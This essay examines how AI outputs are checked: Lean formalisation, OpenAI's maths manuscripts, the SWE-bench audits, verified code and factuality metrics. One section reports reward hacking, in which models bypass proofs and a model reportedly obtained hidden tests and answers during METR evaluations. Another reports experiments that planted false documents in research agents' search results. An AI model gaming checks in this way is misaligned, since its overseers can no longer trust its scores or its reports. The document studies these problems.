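3. It can be very hard to tell whether an object exists. Take a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in a variable n and at least nine others. Let s be the smallest natural number n for which the polynomial is never zero, whatever natural numbers the other variables take. Let r = 1/(s + 1), and claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n.
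4. No program can decide this for every polynomial. Polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of any computer program, so the question becomes whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input. Even a machine that could answer every halting question would fail on some of these.
5. Definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder questions, and there is no hardest level.

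To make the last step precise, they count how many successive limits a computation needs to reach the answer. The halting problem needs one and the polynomial question needs two. No fixed number of limits would be enough for a translator that could handle definitions with any number of layers. They therefore use "any computational problem" to mean any problem that a fixed number of limits can solve.

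They also show how Lean can accept a bad translation of such a text. For example, the polynomial x + y − n has a zero at x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n for which it has no zero. (This example has fewer variables than the theorem requires, but its answer is easy to see.) In Lean's mathematical library, the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. The Lean version therefore sets s = 0 and r = 1, and it compiles, although the r in the text does not exist.

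The last two steps rest on established results about computability, but they concern the worst case. The theorem rules out a translator that succeeds on every polynomial, but it doesn't predict how often a translator will fail on real papers, where authors normally show that an object exists before they use it. Programmers face a similar limit with the halting problem, and they still prove that particular programs stop. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "I can't tell", because the first step requires a definite answer every time. Bastounis and colleagues say that a translator will have to answer "I don't know" in many cases.

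The second step is also open to doubt. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the present King of France is bald" is false rather than meaningless, because it partly claims that such a king exists. If he was right, the text about r can be faithfully translated as "there is a smallest such n, and the r computed from it satisfies the equation", whether or not r exists. A translator can write this in Lean without knowing whether it is true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it only if the proof shows that n exists.

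Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can avoid most of the translation problem by checking the top-level statement. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which nobody is likely to read. But the theorem itself fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader only has to check that line, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, because the kernel checks the rest. If the model mistranslated a lemma, the lemma it wrote was still good enough to prove the theorem. Lean also runs a public leaderboard that uses a program called comparator to check that each submission proves the theorem that was set.

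This shortcut doesn't work for someone who wants to use an intermediate lemma, or for a textbook, where every definition and theorem needs its own check. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several people from Lean's forum who looked at the results. For one book, Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent wrote that the parts of an algebraic geometry book that had been proved were the parts already in Lean's library. These are forum users' judgements of individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the project or for autoformalisation in general. But the kernel had accepted the declarations that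 McCarthy rejected, so a count of accepted declarations is a poor measure of faithfulness.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from the company's repository. A company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may measure different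 things. For results without Lean code, readers have only the manuscript, and OpenAI warned that these results might contain errors.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and updating one citation. Fakti reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

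Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. Experts had barely had time to read the rest, so this figure doesn't estimate how many contain errors. The corrected statements also show why the reader's second question matters. Lean can expose a gap in a proof, but it may still prove a theorem whose statement differs from what its author meant.

Mathematicians broadly expected only a minority of the proofs to contain errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell also expected more errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified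 manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. He said mathematicians would take time to accept the results.

Others complained about the writing, which Lean doesn't check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but argues that a proof that works through a huge number of cases may establish a fact without giving much insight into why it holds. A Lean certificate doesn't address this objection, because the kernel checks only that a proof is valid.

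At the end of November, Infobae still reported a formalised share of about 42% and no withdrawals beyond the original three. OpenAI has promised to keep adding formalisations and corrections. Until it does, mathematicians will have to check the results without Lean code by reading them, which will be slow because there are hundreds of manuscripts.

### Yang–Mills: the code before the proof

Many of the October manuscripts gave readers a written proof but no Lean code, whereas readers had the Lean code for OpenAI's next major claim weeks before they could see the written proof.

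Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. The Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. But it kept the 1,147-page proof private and gave it to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. The company's mathematical advisory group called for the details to be published immediately, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department.

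On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem, but said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This shortcut, which works for Fermat's Last Theorem, is sensible in principle because the committee could leave the million lines to the kernel and concentrate on the statement. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on the same blog, reports that the committee has since released the written proof as well, after what it called "a good deal of controversy".

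But stating Fermat's theorem requires only whole numbers and powers, while a statement about Yang–Mills theory needs a definition of what it means for a quantum field theory to exist. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the blog, argues that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. The blogger says OpenAI's proof shows only weak existence and establishes no comparable properties.

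The blogger is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and two people better placed than most to know what the problem asks seem to disagree with him. Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone". But neither Jaffe's seat nor Witten's praise settles whether the result meets the official conditions. Both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree about whether it solves half of the prize problem. To settle that, someone has to compare the properties in the Lean theorem with those the official description requires.

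## Tests and specifications for programs

The Yang–Mills dispute is about whether a formal statement matches the official description of a problem, but most software has no official description. For example, a shop owner asks for a list of products sorted by price, and the programmer decides how to order two products that cost the same. Programmers usually check the result with unit tests, which run one small part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the one the programmer expects.

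### How one test can be wrong twice

Here is a Python function that should list products from cheapest to dearest, with a unit test for it:

```
def sort_by_price(products):
    return sorted(products, key=lambda p: str(p[1]))

def test_sort_by_price():
    products = [("tea", 3), ("jam", 3), ("bun", 1)]
    expected = [("bun", 1), ("tea", 3), ("jam", 3)]
    assert sort_by_price(products) == expected
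```

The function passes, but it is wrong. It uses "str" to turn the price, p[1], into text, so it sorts prices as text instead of as numbers. This makes no difference while every price has one digit. If the bun cost 10 and the jam 9, the bun would come first, because the character 1 comes before 9.

Suppose a second programmer sorts the prices as numbers and lists products with the same price alphabetically. Her function returns bun, jam, tea. It puts the cheapest product first, as the shop owner asked, but fails the test because the test expects tea before jam.

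A unit test is a partial specification. This one fixes the output for a single list and requires nothing for any other list. It also fixes the order of products with equal prices, which the shop owner left open. The programmer could make the test complete by checking only that prices never fall from one product to the next and that the output contains the same products as the input. It still wouldn't be sound, because it would run only on lists that somebody chose.

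Once the tests exist, they are an external standard, but people choose what to test. In a post on verification, Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified tests AI programmers on bugs that human programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the old code, but not the tests. Its change has to pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 such problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

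OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the bug report doesn't mention. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the model received the report for only one of them.

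The 59.4% rate applies only to these 138 problems, which a strong model kept failing. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. This selection also focused the audit on correct fixes that the tests reject. The audit could provide little evidence about wrong fixes that the tests accept, since it excluded problems that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the report didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or fixes from memory. So a pass on a flawed problem may be evidence that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended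 a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

It withdrew that recommendation after another audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

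The two OpenAI reviews differed most on how many tasks have tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

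### Programs that come with a proof

A programmer can avoid choosing test inputs by proving that the program meets a specification for every input. The specification's precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition states what must be true of the output. For the shop, the postcondition would be that prices never fall and the products are unchanged.

Dafny is a programming language designed for such proofs, and Verus is a tool that adds them to programs written in Rust. In both, the programmer supplies hints, and an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof. A typical hint is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a step, such as "the items placed so far are in order". In Lean, the same kernel checks both mathematical proofs and proofs about programs. Any of these tools can reject a correct program if its proof lacks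 a hint.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked, for each one, for a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
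| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The tasks differed across languages, so the gaps don't measure the languages alone. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worse in Lean mostly because they had trained on proofs in mathematics rather than proofs about code. They also read a random sample of the successes. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's author meant, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or was a poor translation from another language (another 15%).

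Proofs have become much easier for AI since then. In *VeriContest* (May 2026), Xie, Pawagi and colleagues tested ten models on about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. On its first attempt, it wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%, but when given both the code and the specification, it found a proof for only 13.8%. Given only the problem description, it produced all three for 6.8%. With up to ten rounds of repair on a subset of 200 problems, it found proofs for 48.5%.

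In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's problems into 1,325 Lean theorems and report that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them by October. They work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. A proof took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model never needed more than seven of the 40 submissions allowed for each proof, but the result still isn't comparable with a first-attempt score. Opus 5.5 also worked in the benchmark's original Verus format, where it proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts. Those reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them.

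In all these proof tasks, somebody else supplied the specification, and even experts get specifications wrong. In one VeriContest problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The expert-reviewed postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions because it didn't rule out negative numbers other than −1. Xie and colleagues found this by turning postconditions into programs and running them on thousands of deliberately wrong outputs. A postcondition that accepts any wrong output is incomplete, and the method exposed 60 of these in the benchmark. Tests can therefore check the specification that a program is proved to meet.

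A verifier's acceptance rate can be nearly meaningless if nobody checks the specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes programs in Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had proved some things about these programs, such as that they would eventually stop, but not that they returned the right answer.

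Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least zero, a function that always returns 0 meets it, even on the list 5, 3, 7. Flaws in the hidden tests may have caused some of the failures, as happened in SWE-bench, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause.

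A model that writes the specification after reading the code can also copy the code's mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined AI-written specifications that let incorrect programs pass verification. For all three models tested, more than half of these specifications followed the faulty code rather than just being too weak, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. Such cases were much rarer than specifications that failed verification, but they are more dangerous because the verifier certifies the bug. A user can reduce the risk by having someone write the specification before the code exists.

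### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of proof from programs to what AI systems do in the world. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

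An insulin pump makes a simple example. Suppose the world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose by at most 60 points, and the specification requires that glucose never falls below 70. If the reading is G, the pump may give at most

d = (G − 70) / 60 units.

A one-line proof shows that after the dose, glucose is at least G − 60d. At a reading of 190, the pump may give two units, which should leave glucose at 70 or higher. But exercise can make a patient more sensitive to insulin. If each unit now lowers glucose by 80 points, two units take it down to 30, which is dangerous. The proof is valid, but it assumes that each unit lowers glucose by at most 60 points.

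The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that this problem gets worse as the system does more. Engineers understand insulin fairly well, but nobody has an equation for how a population will respond to an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people. A proof based on a poor model of that population may be worse than no proof if people stop looking for problems because of it.

Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. If it allows for a fall of 80 points per unit, the pump gives at most 1.5 units at a reading of 190, and the patient who exercised is safe. The system can also compare its readings with the model's predictions while it runs, and switch to a simple fallback when they disagree. Proponents add that every argument for safety relies on some model of the world. Someone who tests a pump on 200 patients and then sells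 it assumes that other patients will respond the same way. A formal model at least makes the assumption explicit, so critics can examine it.

This is a good reply for pumps, and probably for power grids and aircraft, where engineers know the main variables and can measure them. The cautious model does make the pump treat high glucose more slowly. The fallback helps only if the disagreement shows up in time, because the pump can't take back insulin it has already given. The reply is much weaker for an assistant that talks to people about anything. A model cautious enough to cover every reaction might rule out every useful answer, and nobody has the precise definition of "acceptable effects" that the proposal would need. The proposal is more convincing for AI systems with narrow jobs than as a general solution.

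### Training against a checker

Developers can use tests and proofs to train a model as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker replaces the reward model used in RLHF. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares this to practice, which he says requires that the model be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive a reward for them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

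The method avoids one weakness of human ratings, because a confident tone doesn't help a program pass a test. But it rewards whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a hard problem 99% of the time and gets 10% of those attempts right. The other 1% of the time, it uses a trick that always passes. The simplest form of training teaches the model to imitate the attempts that passed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 99 honest ones and 10 tricks pass, so the trick's share of the model's attempts rises from 1% to 9% after one round of training. It reaches 50% after a second round and 91% after a third.

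This calculation assumes that the model's honest solutions don't improve in the meantime. If they improved enough to pass every time, the trick would have no advantage, because both would earn the same reward. So the pressure to exploit a checker is strongest on problems the model can't yet solve.

Tests that served programmers well can fail as training targets. A programmer trying to fix a bug makes ordinary mistakes, and ordinary tests catch many of them. But training searches through a huge number of attempts and reinforces any that pass, even one that no honest programmer would write. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for passing two simple tests produced more programs that students wrongly approved. Proof checkers need protection too. Bursuc and colleagues found that models tried to bypass the proof instead of writing it, and added a program to catch this. Serbanuta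 and colleagues accept a Lean proof only if the theorem is unchanged, character for character, and the proof depends on no extra axioms.

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found so much exploitation in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not get a reliable measurement. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Some of Sol's runs obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on how it scored those runs:

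| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these numbers a robust measure of Sol's ability. Counting a cheating run as a failure probably underrates the model, which might have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out cheating runs seems fairest, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR evidently did not believe the highest figure, since it concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

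The runs don't show why Sol cheated. Training on checkable rewards is a plausible cause, but METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. Even with automatic tests, the score depends on a human judgement about which solutions count as cheating.

### Work that is hard to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of checking it. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. The standard example is a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but seconds to check. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, and a checker can judge each solution quickly, judge many at once, give results that closely track quality, and rank solutions by how good they are.

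Wei's first condition, "objective truth", is looser than an external standard. Wei defines it as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are, and people can agree on a bad test.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that these are easy to check. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so they can't show that AI succeeded because the tasks were easy to check.

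VeriContest provides a small amount of mixed evidence on whether AI does better at tasks that are easier to check. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 did worst at writing proofs, which a computer can check completely, and much better at specifications, which are harder to judge. So ease of checking did not predict which task the model was better at. But by October a newer model could prove everything in the benchmark, partly because it could submit a proof, read the errors and try again. Ease of checking seems to better predict how fast AI improves at a task once developers put effort into it.

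The word "proportional" is too strong. Language models have learned to write good condolence letters from human writing and human ratings, even though no program can mark a letter as correct. AI can therefore do some work that is hard to check, but training for that work has to rely more on human approval, which can reward persuasion instead of accuracy.

Developers can sometimes make such work easier to check by preparing test cases or answer keys. Wei points out that running good test cases is much faster than reading the code, and that an answer key similarly speeds up checking a maths problem. The SWE-bench audits show that this preparation takes a lot of care. It also works only where somebody can find the answers in advance. Wei gives the example of advice to eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to write but would take years to test on a large population. A long essay is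 also slow to check, often slower than it was to write, but many of its claims are about what a document or dataset contains, and a reader can look those up one at a time.

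## Checking claims against documents and data

An AI model that says Jacob Zuma is South Africa's president is wrong, because Cyril Ramaphosa took office in February 2018. But the model could still cite a 2017 newspaper article that supports the claim. The article was accurate when it was published, and the newspaper may be an excellent one.

Someone checking a citation could ask whether the cited article supports the claim, whether the article is reliable, or whether the claim is true. Attribution covers only whether the article supports the claim, so even a true claim can fail it, for example if the model names the right president but cites a page about South African wine. Many published "factuality" scores measure only this kind of support.

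### From a page of text to a score

A long answer is often partly right, so graders usually check it claim by claim. Suppose a model writes: "Napoleon died at Longwood House. It is now a museum." The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, such as "It is now a museum."
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone: "Longwood House is now a museum."
3. Search for evidence about the claim.
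4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A search engine does the third step, and a language model usually does the splitting, rewriting and judging. An influential version is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, SAFE's score combines precision P and recall R:

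P = S / (S + N)

R = the smaller of 1 and S / K

score = 2PR / (P + R)

Scoring only precision would reward a model for writing one safe sentence and stopping. Recall rewards an answer for including enough facts, but *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that usually nobody can list every fact an ideal answer should contain. SAFE therefore measures recall against a target number of supported claims, K.

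Take an answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and let K be 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80 and recall is 40/64 = 0.625, so the score is

2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / (0.80 + 0.625) ≈ 0.70.

With K at 178, the same answer would score 0.35. Real models' scores also vary widely with K. *HalluLens* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64, and 66.4 with K at 178. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, which lets a reader see whether a low score comes from errors or from brevity.

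### How splitting changes the result

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examines the claims that SAFE extracts. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If SAFE split five of the 40 supported claims in the earlier answer into four pieces each, and the evidence supported every piece, the same text would have 55 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and its score would rise from 0.70 to 0.85.

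Splitting can also dilute an error. "Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum in Paris" is false because the house is on the island of Saint Helena. But a splitter may turn the sentence into three claims, two of which are true: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, and that it is in Paris.

Other claims lose their meaning out of context. FActScore, an older metric, extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but a search engine can't determine from that sentence whom "his" refers to. SAFE's rewriting step is meant to fix this, but some sentences can't be split without changing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Extracting "impeachment should be reserved for serious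 misconduct" from it turns a claim about history into an opinion.

VeriScore skips opinions and fiction, and uses the neighbouring sentences as context when it extracts each claim. Human raters preferred its extracted claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Better extraction doesn't help when the search finds nothing relevant. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with up to ten search results each, where a result was a title, a link and a short extract. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, nearly always because they left some part of the claim unsettled. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model can score badly for writing things that are hard to look up. *Beyond Precision* (2026)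 separates the two, so readers can at least see how many claims the evidence contradicts.

### Google's FACTS benchmarks

A benchmark can avoid the search problem by supplying the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests from Google. In the Grounding test, a model answers a request using only the document provided. In the other three, it answers factual questions from memory (Parametric), with a search engine (Search) or about an image (Multimodal). Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score of 15 models, at 68.8%. By March 2026, the top scores were 76% on Grounding, 86% on Search and 79% on Parametric, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

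Subtracting a model's score from 100% does not give the share of its claims that are wrong. In the Grounding test, a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. In the Parametric test, declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. GPT-5 mini scored 16% on that test after declining 68% of the questions.

Grounding tests only whether a claim can be attributed to the document. If the document contains a mistake and the model corrects it using information from its training, the correction counts against the model. This rule is right for someone who wants a faithful summary of a contract, but bad for someone who wants to know whether a medical leaflet is correct.

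Even with the document in front of them, the judges make many mistakes. Two models do the grading, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had already rated, and the published rates imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
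| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |

A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either model did, but it would never have caught an error. The leaderboard gives a margin of error of about two points for most Grounding scores, but this accounts only for the choice of questions, not the judges' mistakes. If the judges are equally harsh on every model, the ranking may still be right. But a gap of three or four points between two models is weak evidence that one is more faithful to its documents.

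### Citations in research reports

Deep-research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests nine public systems, five of them in a deep-research mode, on 303 questions. It splits each answer into statements and uses GPT-5 to judge whether each listed source supports each statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for. The paper also measures the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

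Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, ignored the citations. They collected 900 reports from nine systems, and a fact-checking agent extracted the statements that could be checked and searched the web for evidence on each. It labelled a statement right if the evidence supported it, wrong if the evidence contradicted it, and unknown if there wasn't enough. Three companies' deep-research systems appear in both audits:

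| | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 79% | 50% | 58% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 13% | 54% | 98% |
| Statements labelled right | 76% | 77% | 59% |
| Statements labelled wrong | 6% | 5% | 15% |
| Statements labelled unknown | 18% | 19% | 26% |

The top two rows come from Venkit and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's and Gemini's systems had almost the same share of correct statements, but Gemini's reports left four times as many statements without support. The audits used different questions and checkers, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a system can write mostly true reports with poor citations. Readers would have to find the evidence again to check such a report.

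Across all nine systems in Wang and colleagues' audit, 4–15% of the statements were wrong and 14–29% were unknown. These are rates for 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better. The checkers in both audits are also noisy. Venkit and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on support with people's on 100 pairs and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. They left out about 15% of the web pages because they couldn't read them, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall could have counted as unsupported. Their figure for Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Oddly, 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate even though almost none of its relevant statements had support. This could happen if most of the accurate citations were on statements the audit considered irrelevant.

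Wang and colleagues' agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. An expert reviewed 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and judged the agent right in 70% of them. The agent's thorough searching probably found things the first experts missed, but the review wasn't fully independent because the expert's assistant and the agent both ran on OpenAI models.

### When the source itself is false

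Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what research agents do with a false document that looks credible. In one of their 100 tasks, a chemist asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false document says that the chemistry program Gaussian 23 has a new keyword, "isotropic_field", that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. All of this is invented. If an agent repeats the claim and cites the document, it will pass a check of whether the cited source supports the claim, even though the claim is false.

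The researchers inserted the documents directly into the search results of two open-source research agents, without publishing anything to the public web. They ran each agent with three different language models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The share of misled reports rose from zero with no planted document to 54.7% with one.

The 54.7% shows that the agents had little resistance to a misleading document when one turned up. It doesn't measure how often agents are misled in practice, because nobody knows how often such documents turn up in real searches. The zero is weak evidence of the agents' normal accuracy, since an agent would be very unlikely to invent the same keyword by itself.

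Before the experiment, five models with access to search checked every candidate document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five then powered the agents. So while writing reports, the agents often missed falsehoods that their models could spot when asked to check a document.

Reports adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when the documents looked like research papers, 53% when they looked like blog posts, 44% for news articles and 38% for social-media posts. Attributing a paper to an obscure institution instead of a prestigious one lowered the rate from 61% to 46%. Timing had a larger effect than presentation. When the documents appeared in the last search before writing, 86% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 41% when they appeared in the first search. An agent that finds a false claim early has more chances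 to find other evidence that changes its conclusion.

Google's Gemini Deep Research was also misled, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as the user's own files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a web page. But the rate was only 8% when the files were attributed to obscure institutions.

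One of the open-source agents was also tested with two defences, an instruction to verify every important claim and a second agent that checked the finished report. Without a defence, the agent was misled in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Both defences together cut this to as little as 15% for one model, but left it at 62% for another. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

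### Copies, old pages and missing records

Several planted documents on one topic could carry the names of different institutions but repeat the same invented claim. A checker that counts supporting pages would treat five such documents as five confirmations, even though they share one source. A majority vote has the same problem when judges copy one another. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by asking the agents for independent sources that don't seem to repeat the same unsupported claim. This advice is sensible but hard to follow from search results alone, because a copied article often doesn't name its source. It is easier to look for the original evidence. For example, the Gaussian documents all cite a 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis* that a reader won't be able to find.

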